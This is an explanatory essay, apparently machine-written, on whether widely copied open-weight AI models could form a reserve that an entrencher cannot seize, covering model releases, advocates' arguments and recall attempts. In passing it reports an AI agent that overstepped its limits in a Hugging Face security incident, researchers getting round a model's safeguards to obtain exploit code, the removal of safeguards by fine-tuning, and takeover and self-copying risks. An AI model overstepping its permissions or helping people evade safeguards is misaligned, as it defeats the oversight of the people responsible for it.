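# Widely copied open-weight models as a reserve that no single actor can seize

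## What open-weight models are and what a reserve against entrenched power would be

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone may download and run on their own computers. The best-known families are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. People have downloaded them many millions of times from hosting platforms such as Hugging Face.

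Some advocates of open release argue that it would help opponents of a ruler, government, company or small group that used AI to make its hold on power very hard to reverse. Copies of capable models would already be on machines in many countries, and this "entrencher" could not collect them all. The copies would form a reserve of AI capability that opponents could later use. The reserve's value depends partly on how these models work.

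### Weights, training and running

A language model like the ones behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively small amount of code that does arithmetic with them. To run the model, a computer converts the user's text into numbers, passes these through many layers of multiplication and addition with the weights, and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. A long answer takes thousands of these rounds, and the weights stay the same throughout.

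Training sets a model's weights, which start as random values. The developer's computers work through trillions of word fragments, compare the model's predictions with the text that follows, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds use example answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions. For the largest models, training takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months, and it produces a set of files.

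Those files cost far more to make than to copy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that once a model's weights are online, anyone can obtain the model, even without the resources to develop one. DeepSeek (2026) reports that its V4.1-Flash model has 552 billion weights. DeepSeek stores each weight in about one byte, so the model takes up a little over half a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

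Two cheaper kinds of training, fine-tuning and distillation, start from an existing model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to adapt the model to a language or a trade. CSET notes that it needs far less computing than the original run. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that users can also fine-tune away a developer's safeguards with little cost or effort. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It needs only the other model's answers, so keeping weights secret does not prevent it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic warned US policymakers that Chinese companies were querying American models on a large scale to build cheaper ones, according to a Chinese commentary, 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026).

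### Open, closed and open-source

A closed model's weights stay on the computers of the developer or its partners. Users send text over the internet and get text back. The developer can log what they ask, refuse some requests, change the model overnight or end the service, and a government with authority over the developer may be able to order any of this. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, The Straits Times reported in *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). The withdrawal was temporary, but customers had no copy to use while it lasted.

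字母榜 also describes a smaller case in which a local copy made a difference. Hugging Face was investigating a security incident in which an AI agent had overstepped its limits. Safety restrictions prevented some closed tools from helping with the forensic work. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, went through more than 17,000 of the agent's operations and contained the intrusion.

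Open weights provide less than open-source software does. Programmers can rebuild an open-source program because they have its source code. The nearest equivalent for a model would include its training code and a full account of its training data, which developers seldom publish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source AI. Some models are fully open. Mozilla describes, for example, a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. But most of any reserve would consist of weights alone. Their holder can run, copy and fine-tune the model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or look up what went into it.

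Licences legally limit what people may do with published weights, but they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly forbade it. A reserve therefore probably depends more on people having the files than on their having permission to use them.

### Entrenchment with AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might seize a state, begins with the observation that even dictators have always relied on soldiers, civil servants and a working population. These people can refuse to cooperate, and a regime is in danger when enough of them do.

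Sufficiently advanced AI would weaken that check in several ways. Autonomous weapons and robots could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems in ministries could carry out orders that officials would have leaked or delayed, and could expand surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents. Strikes lose their force once machines can do the strikers' jobs. Forethought adds that after a coup, the new ruler could replace even the allies who helped, and might stay in power indefinitely by deploying AI systems that keep pursuing the ruler's goals.

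Forethought describes systems far more capable than those of 2025, and much of the danger arises only if armies and governments install them. Surveillance needs the least new technology, since sorting intercepted messages or matching faces does not require superhuman ability. Power could therefore become entrenched gradually, with the tools for watching people in place well before anyone can do without those people's labour.

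Undoing entrenched power might require AI that the entrencher doesn't control. If refusing to cooperate no longer works, opponents need another source of strength. They would have to plan, protect their communications, find weaknesses in the regime's computer systems, reach the public and perhaps run services of their own, all against an adversary with vast amounts of machine labour. That may be hopeless with human effort alone. If they used a closed model, they would depend on a company that can see every request and that the entrencher may own, regulate or threaten. They could avoid both problems by running a copy of an open-weight model on their own hardware.

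This makes a reserve one of several possible routes to reversal. Foreign governments might also intervene, or the ruling group might split. A reserve matters most if prevention has failed. Forethought's own proposals aim mainly at prevention, through audits, rules on government use and the sharing of capabilities among several independent parties. Such sharing need not involve publishing weights.

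### The releases so far

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Only approved researchers were given access, but somebody leaked the weights within about a week. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 with up to 70 billion parameters, and businesses could use it for free unless they had more than 700 million monthly users. CSET cites it as an example of a model whose licence does not meet the open-source criteria. The largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters. Özcan and colleagues note that Llama 4, released in April 2025, fell short of expectations.

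*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama. Alibaba released its first Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, in August 2023. Qwen2.5 followed in September 2024, in sizes from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, with restrictive licences on the 3-billion and 72-billion versions. Qwen3, released in April 2025, had up to 235 billion parameters and used Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows almost any use, change or redistribution. In September 2025, Qwen passed Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face.

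DeepSeek took a similar path with its licences. V3, released in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters and terms that limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. R1, a model of the same size trained to reason step by step, followed in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. Its performance at low cost startled investors so much that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Both models use a "mixture of experts" design, which processes each word fragment with only a small part of the weights, so they cost less to run than their size suggests.

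DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, with 1.6 trillion parameters in its Pro version. In September the company released the smaller V4.1-Flash, again under the MIT licence, as Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, and began sending all requests for V4-Pro to the new model. Customers of DeepSeek's service could no longer use the old flagship, but anyone who had downloaded it still had a copy.

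At the end of 2026 Chinese developers lead open releases, but none of them leads on every measure. Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi hold most of the places among the most popular open models on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the platform's autumn report. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen alone. The strongest candidates on capability are Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which each solved 69% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot released its weights on 27 July. *China Focus* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it the largest open-weight model to date and put it third in the overall ranking of the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind two closed American models. By November Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model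 in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) had named a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Alibaba's position is more mixed. In November it withheld the weights of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). In December it released the weights of a much smaller related model (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). Withholding the flagship's weights affects new releases but not the copies of earlier models already in circulation.

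Western developers have regained some ground. In October, the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Meta has also returned to open releases, with a 30-billion-parameter model under an Apache licence. Still, the strongest current open-weight models come largely from companies under one government.

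### What "reserve" might mean

Someone who calls widely copied open-weight models a reserve may mean that the copies will survive, that people will be able to use them, or that the models are strong enough to matter. Each claim needs separate evidence, and one can be true of a model when another is not.

For copies to survive, an intact set of files has to exist somewhere the entrencher cannot get at it. Download counts are only rough evidence of such copies, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and copies passed from hand to hand are never counted. Meinhardt and colleagues caution that no central source has the full picture of where open models have spread. The counts also show wide copying most clearly for the weakest models, and are little evidence of it for the models that would matter most. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account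 for 83% of all downloads from Hugging Face and those with over 100 billion for just 1%, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a summary of the platform's summer report.

Using a copy requires electricity, working software, skilled people and chips with enough memory. Under an entrencher, it may also require secrecy. Kimi K3 is hard to use because, even with each weight compressed to half a byte, it would take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

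Strength is harder to assess because it depends on the task and the adversary. A frozen copy, one that receives no further training, stays as capable as it was at release. That may be enough for translating leaflets or checking software for security flaws, which require only a certain level of ability. But the copy may be nearly worthless for hacking or defending against an opponent with a much better model. For example, copies of the 65-billion-parameter version of the first Llama almost certainly survive, and a well-equipped desktop computer can run them, but they would be little help in a contest with anyone who has a leading model of 2026.

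## The argument for open release as a safeguard, premise by premise

Few people have set out the case for a reserve from start to finish. Its parts lie scattered over a decade of interviews, essays and open letters, many of them mainly about business competition or the safety of AI itself. Put together, they make an argument with five premises:

1. Once people in many countries have copied a model's weights, nobody can collect or destroy all the copies.
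2. Whoever holds a copy can run it without anyone's permission.
3. The copies stay capable enough to matter in a struggle with an entrencher.
4. They help the entrencher's opponents at least as much as they help the entrencher.
5. Developers keep releasing new open-weight models.

If all five premises hold, an entrencher cannot take AI away from everyone else, and opponents can keep using it for as long as the struggle lasts.

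Weaker claims need fewer premises. The claim that copies will survive needs only premise 1. The claim that opponents will be able to use them also needs premise 2, and the claim that the models would be strong enough to change the outcome needs premises 3 and 4 as well. For jobs such as hacking, in which a frozen copy would face ever better models, that last claim also needs premise 5. Opponents would then depend on new releases as well as old copies. That makes the argument much more fragile, because an entrencher who cannot recall the old copies may still be able to stop new releases.

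Premise 4 compares what each side gains, since the entrencher can download the models too. A government that already has better closed models gains little from an open one, but a regime with no models of its own might gain a great deal.

### OpenAI's founding and Scott Alexander's reply

OpenAI's founders made an early and influential statement of the idea when they announced the organisation in December 2015, writing that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, 2015). Elon Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that if everyone had "AI powers", no small group could have an AI superpower. Levy asked whether a "Dr. Evil" could also use OpenAI's work. Sam Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably do the same. He was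 more worried about a Dr. Evil who had the only powerful AI, with nothing to counteract it.

Altman's answer is a form of premise 4. He argues that good people outnumber bad ones, so giving everyone the same tool favours the good. This follows only if the holders are about equally strong. A government with a thousand times as many chips as its opponents can run about a thousand times as many copies of the same model. Altman and Musk also hoped to prevent a monopoly from forming, whereas a reserve has to work after someone has already gained an advantage over the others.

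The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. If Dr. Good publishes everything along the way, Dr. Amoral can download the AI and switch it on before the tests are finished, so the least careful person in the world determines when it is first used.

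Alexander also doubted that the feared monopoly was much of a threat. On his view, the government could regulate or break up a company that grew too powerful, so open release would not be needed to stop it. The company could escape only if its AI became able to defeat the US military before officials could respond. But if AI can improve that fast, openly released models would not protect anyone either.

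That dilemma relies on the state to stop the entrencher, so it does not cover cases where the state is the entrencher. Alexander's closest example is the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons and mostly failed to press its advantage. This is a single case, and that government had to face elections.

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, came to share the worry about careless rivals. In an email that the programmer Simon Willison later quoted, he wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and that "open" could mean that everyone would share the benefits, even if the science stayed secret.

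Alexander moved the other way, and by August 2026 called himself neutral in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. The earlier objection had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a leading laboratory. Training turned out to need so much computing power that people who download a model can use it but not improve on it. Alexander now grants that open weights could make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs", because only a model on one's own machine is one's own property. However, open weights came to look less dangerous because their holders cannot improve them, and a reserve would fall behind for the same reason.

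### Bostrom on openness and computing power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work on the question when he wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and ideas promptly; releasing the weights of powerful models was not yet a live issue. If all developers know the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them then stay close to the front, and one is less likely to pull far enough ahead to keep the benefits of AI for itself. A government would also find AI harder to "scoop up" if people in many countries were already developing it. This last point resembles premise 1, but applies to knowledge instead of files.

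A less welcome consequence of the same reasoning is that openness would tie influence over AI more closely to existing wealth and power. Once everyone has the algorithms, computing power matters more, and money can buy it and governments can partly control it. Bostrom saw that this might appeal to people who would rather see existing governments, elites and ordinary citizens in control than whichever laboratory happened to make the breakthrough. It would not reassure anyone who fears an existing government.

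Bostrom also described a case in which openness makes capture by a small group more likely. If the world already had plenty of suitable hardware and lacked only one final idea, a small team could start from openly shared knowledge, add the missing idea and take the lead. Without openness, the team would have to make all the earlier discoveries itself, which strongly favours large organisations.

On premise 5, Bostrom pointed out that a developer can be open while the stakes are low and stop when they rise. A reversible policy of openness therefore cannot be a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. This point applies fully to future releases, but not to weights that are already public.

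On balance, Bostrom leaned against openness about code and science in the final stages of development. Nobody could pause in a tight race, because a team that took six more months to make a finished system safe might lose its lead to a less careful one.

### Zuckerberg, Buterin and Brooks

Mark Zuckerberg gave the argument its most prominent corporate backing in July 2024, in an open letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which Meta published alongside Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that Meta itself needed them to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. He expected governments and large institutions to keep small bad actors from misusing the models, because everyone would have similar models and the institutions would have more computing power. This reasoning counts against open models as a reserve,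 because if the side with more computing power wins when the models are equal, the likely winner is the actor trying to entrench its power.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was concerned with tyranny more directly. In a 2023 essay quoted by the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, he complained of plans to save the world that give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and hope they use it wisely. His alternative, developed in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), is to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack without handing more power to central authorities. Typical examples are air filters, vaccines that any modern hospital could make, and secure software.

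Buterin argued that spreading AI widely may prevent a dictatorship by the particular group one fears. But if attacking stays easier than defending, he warned, the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who offers protection and then stays in power permanently. Open release could in that case help someone entrench their power, since frightened people may accept a strong ruler. On this account, premise 4 depends on how well the rest of society can defend itself as well as on the models.

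Buterin also qualified premise 2. If rules on legal liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips might run only if three international bodies signed an approval every week. The signatures would cover every device or none, so nobody could use them to shut down only one side's machines. Consumer computers would be exempt, but anyone running a very large open-weight model on industrial hardware would then need permission.

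*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, questioned how decentralised such technologies are, since anyone can own a solar panel but only a large organisation can manufacture one. Similarly, millions of people can hold the files of an open-weight model, but new models come from a small number of companies with enough chips to train them.

Ben Brooks discussed the supply of new models in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers in August 2025. OpenAI had just released its first open language model in half a decade, partly because the model was weaker than its best closed ones. Meta had delayed its largest open model and, citing new safety concerns, suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models to itself. Bostrom had allowed for this kind of retreat when he noted that openness can be reversed. Brooks feared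 "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to rent essential tools from a handful of companies. He wrote that users of a closed model have only written promises of privacy and continued access, while those who run an open model have a technical guarantee.

Brooks wanted openness by default for the strongest models too, so he evidently did not think older models would be enough. But he conceded that perhaps only a few rich firms could afford to train the strongest ones, and that those firms might share them only for a time. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, responded to the same difficulty by calling for a research commons with enough computing power and talent to build leading models in the open. Without something like this, premise 5 depends on the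 business plans of a few companies.

### The industry letter of July 2026

Open weights became the subject of a public dispute in July 2026. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). One option was sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models.

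On 24 July a group of companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, one of the signatories, put their number at 35 in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). The list later grew to more than 200 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading laboratory that declined, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island*. OpenAI's signature was somewhat surprising, because two days before the letter appeared Axios had run a story headlined *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

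The signatories' case is mostly commercial. Start-ups, universities and established firms can build on an open model without paying to train one. Competition among suppliers lowers prices. Customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one provider. The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they point out that closed models can also suffer break-ins, misuse and hidden faults. They write that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers.

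The phrase "single point of failure" comes close to the argument for a reserve, but the letter does not make that argument. A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops the whole system, such as a provider that goes offline or raises its prices. An entrencher, by contrast, would want the provider to keep running under its orders. The letter's point supports open release as a safeguard against tyranny only if one adds that somebody could capture the providers and that the courts and elections that normally restrain such a person would have failed.

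The people who need protection are also different. The letter is about lawful customers, who can buy chips, hire engineers and sue a supplier. Opponents of an entrenched ruler may be unable to do any of this, and they need their copies to survive a government that is looking for them. They also need better models than most customers do. The signatories recommend cheap, specialised models for everyday work and the most powerful ones only for the hardest problems. A model well behind the best can therefore be enough for a hospital or a factory, but it may not be enough for a resistance movement facing the best models.

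Competition between companies is weak evidence for premise 4. In *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of its 2024 report on open weights, the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA) expected open models to make the market for applications more competitive. It did not expect much change among the developers of the most advanced models, because computing power and skilled staff would remain scarce. Open weights could create an appearance of competition while a few companies still controlled these scarce resources. A government may also have authority over all the competing firms, however many there are.

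### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and customer control.

Amodei's post discusses tyranny more than the letter does. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He thinks this danger exists whether or not the government publishes the weights, and that the worst model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and security ministry. He would rather keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation.

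This does not rule out a reserve, since a secret model in Beijing does not erase public copies elsewhere. Amodei relies on staying ahead, which works if the leading country remains free. Staying ahead offers no remedy against someone who controls the leading country or company and is entrenching their power, and that is when a reserve would matter most.

Amodei's other worry is misuse. He wants compulsory safety tests worldwide before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Krikorian objected to the underlying idea that closed models are safer because their developers can cut people off. He argued that a laboratory can revoke access only for its own customers, and the people Amodei fears were never customers. There is "no single kill switch to throw" for the two million open models already on Hugging Face, many of which are small enough to run on a laptop.

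This only half answers Amodei. Closing American models would not remove the open ones already in circulation, but it does not follow that releasing a more dangerous one would be harmless. Compulsory tests before release would also affect the reserve, because the body running them could block useful models as well as dangerous ones. How much that matters depends on who runs the tests and whether an entrencher could take control of them.

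### The cost of copies that nobody can recall

The wide copying that prevents someone trying to entrench their power from confiscating a model also prevents the police from confiscating it from terrorists, so misuse is a direct objection to relying on open models as a reserve. Built-in safeguards do little to help, since users can easily remove them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models without safeguards.

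In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to quantify the tradeoff. He estimated that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of those expected deaths came from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID killed around 30 million people, and he thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the rest must come from the increase beyond 0.1 points and from the possibility of something worse than COVID. He called the estimate quite uncertain.

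At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that ordinary economic benefits could make up for this. He still thought release was probably worth it, because open weights let outside researchers study how to keep AI under control and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 30% and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On these figures, a release would make up for a year of expected deaths if it reduced the later danger by one part in 16,000.

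The result depends almost entirely on how large the later danger is and whether open weights reduce it. One commenter on the essay objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain. He refused to campaign for such releases, which he called "a large tax in blood", but thought that people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against them.

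Greenblatt hardly considers a reserve in this calculation. He mentions coups once, as a danger that greater public awareness might reduce beforehand, and does not count any use of the models after a coup has succeeded. Counting that use would strengthen the case for release. But he also expected release to become harmful once models could speed up AI research by about 50% or copy themselves and survive on their own. Models that capable would probably be among the most useful to an opposition, so the strongest reserve would include models he expected to be harmful to release.

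Supporters of open release answer that a model is only one part of an attack. Brooks listed other places to stop an attack, such as the companies that sell synthetic DNA or fertiliser, banks and social media platforms. He wanted restrictions only where there was confident evidence of serious harm, and wrote in 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors a negligible advantage. That claim now looks doubtful for hacking, since a year later Alexander described AI as very good at it and perhaps superhuman. The signatories of the July letter reply that defenders need comparable models to find and fix weaknesses first. This is plausible for software, since a company can test and repair its own systems, but defence is harder in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The forum post *Some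 thoughts on open-source AI*, otherwise favourable to openness, argues similarly that infrastructure can improve while human bodies stay about as vulnerable as they are now.

Alexander offers a different reassurance, based on how incompetent most bioterrorists have been. The median attack on the list he consulted killed nobody. He thinks AI would probably make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and that governments would panic and ban open weights after the first deaths. He admits that attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so the warning might not come in time. This reassurance is also hard to combine with the idea of a reserve, because a ban effective enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists would probably keep them from an entrencher's opponents too. A ban that only stopped new releases would leave existing copies available to everyone, including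 terrorists.

Leaving out the most dangerous knowledge may be the best way to reduce the harm from open release. Greenblatt recommends removing virology from the training data of open models that could otherwise help amateurs make biological weapons, and screening DNA orders better. An opposition movement could do without virology far more easily than without planning, translation or secure communications. Harmful hacking skills are harder to separate from useful ones, because a model that can find weaknesses in a regime's computers can also find them in a hospital's.

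## Whether released copies can be recalled or banned

The first premise is that nobody can collect or destroy every copy of a widely copied model. Özcan and colleagues assume this, and it has held so far. But in the well-known cases, companies deleted their own pages or sent takedown requests to other websites, and no government tried to find and remove the copies.

### Three withdrawn models

Meta intended the first Llama model, then spelled LLaMA, only for approved researchers. On 3 March 2023 somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop soon reported that anyone could easily get the model through various torrents. A torrent needs no central server because everyone who downloads the files also shares pieces of them, so the files stay available as long as a few people with complete sets remain online. The model's four sizes totalled about 235 gigabytes, which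 one user downloaded in 98 minutes.

Meta could complain only to websites with an owner. On 20 March it sent a copyright notice to GitHub, where programmers share code, about a script that downloaded the weights. Other users had made many copies of the script's page. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 pages because, according to its note on the notice from Meta (2023), the network had more than a hundred members and Meta accused all or most of them of the same infringement. Meta also wrote to Hugging Face, where osanseviero posted a public warning, *Legal issue(s)*, on one of the pages concerned and invited both sides to comment. A later visitor complained that the linked discussion was dead.

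The torrents kept working, copies of the script survived on private servers, and converted versions of all four sizes stayed on Hugging Face itself for years. Three months after the leak, two US senators complained that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). In July Meta released the stronger Llama 2 to the public, and it then had little reason to pursue copies of the old model.

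Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and withdrew it within about a day, explaining that they had forgotten a compulsory test for toxic output. The withdrawal had almost no effect on the availability of the two published versions, with 7 billion and 141 billion parameters, because people had already downloaded both. They put copies back on Hugging Face, as the Apache licence allowed, and commercial services later sold access to the larger version. The withdrawal did stop the release of a 70-billion-parameter version, which the researchers had announced but not yet uploaded.

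In late August 2024, the American company Runway deleted the original Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, without a public explanation. Programs that downloaded the model from that page stopped working. The interruption was short, because volunteers soon opened a mirror on the same platform and many users already had the file, which is only about 4 gigabytes, on their own drives. It still surprised many people who had only a link to the model but thought they had a copy.

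These withdrawals were easy tests of whether copies survive, because nobody threatened users with prison, and Microsoft and Runway made no serious effort to remove other people's copies, which the licences permitted. All three models were popular, which is why people noticed the withdrawals and saved the files. An obscure model can disappear along with its page and hardly anyone will write about it, so the known cases are biased towards survival. A reserve would presumably consist of popular models, so this bias matters less than the absence of a determined opponent.

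### An order that switched off a closed model

The US government had Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn without having to search for copies. Anthropic had released both on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use and Mythos had fewer, for selected security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. The directive required it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer the same day. The company said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

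The order affected companies that used Fable through other software, as well as people who used it on Anthropic's website. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. It warned the law firm's clients to look for sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that sent requests to Fable in the background. Some of these switched to Anthropic's newest model automatically, so a company might have come to depend on Fable without choosing it. Anthropic's older models remained available.

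The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tried could write the same exploit. One of them was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which an order to an American company could not affect. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the order did very little to reduce hacking ability worldwide.

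The government approved Mythos for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, with a new filter, and customers could not keep the earlier version. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

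If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, three days of downloading would probably have made them impossible to recall. An advocate of a reserve would welcome that, but it would alarm a government that really had found a dangerous fault, because no filter added later could have reached the copies.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the order revealed enormous power over leading models and the lack of a coherent legal framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Those conditions would strongly favour anyone trying to entrench their power. An article on the legal site Lawfare described a loss of customer trust that would outlast the reversal. The Japanese laboratory Sakana began advertising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers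 around the world to use open weights so that they could "control their fate".

### What download counts measure

Recall would be impossible if people had downloaded a model a billion times and kept every copy. Meta announced in March 2025 that Llama had reached a billion downloads. Three months earlier it had reported 650 million, including downloads of derivatives, models that other people had made from Llama. Hugging Face then held more than 85,000 of these. Alibaba's Qwen had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026, and it has more than 170,000 derivatives. About a week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, counted over 500 derivatives with 2.5 million downloads between them, five times the official version's total. The figures differ in what they cover and over what period, so they can't be used to rank the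 three families.

Hugging Face's download counts do not measure how many copies people kept. The site does not check whether anyone received the weights. For most models it counts requests for a small settings file, so a program that reads only that file adds to the total. If a company tests its software twenty times a day, and each test downloads a model to a fresh machine that is then wiped, the tests add 7,300 downloads in a year and leave no copies.

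Derivatives are somewhat better evidence, because someone had to use the model to make them. Many contain a complete set of altered weights and would still work if the original disappeared. Others are adapters, small files of changes that are useless without the original. Names can also mislead. DeepSeek released six smaller models under R1's name, but they were Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's outputs, so someone who saved one does not have R1.

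Some users of open-weight models do not have their own copy of the weights. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give weights away to sell the services around them and profit from the dependence that follows. A business that rents Qwen on Alibaba's cloud is in much the same position as Anthropic's customers were in June, except that it could download the weights if it acted in time.

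No one publishes figures on how many people hold a complete set of a model's files, in how many places and under how many governments, though these would be useful for assessing a reserve. A torrent does show how many participants have a full set at a given moment. The largest models may have few lasting copies, since they make up a tiny share of downloads and few people keep a terabyte of files they can't run.

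### How many copies are enough

A single surviving copy can be enough, because it can quickly and easily be copied thousands of times. Suppose each of *n* copies has probability *q* of being lost, and the losses are independent, meaning that the loss of one copy makes the loss of another no more likely. The probability of losing them all is then *q*ⁿ, so the probability that at least one survives is 1 − *q*ⁿ.

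If a search has a 0.9 probability of finding each of 50 copies, independently of the others, it will find 45 on average, but the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

If all the copies are in three countries and the entrencher has an independent 90% chance of clearing each country completely, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, however many copies each country holds.

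| Where the copies are | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| 50 independent places, each with a 90% chance of loss | 99.5% |
| 50 independent places, each with a 99% chance of loss | 39% |
| Three countries, each with a 90% chance of total loss | 27% |
| The same three, plus a fourth with a 50% chance of total loss | 64% |

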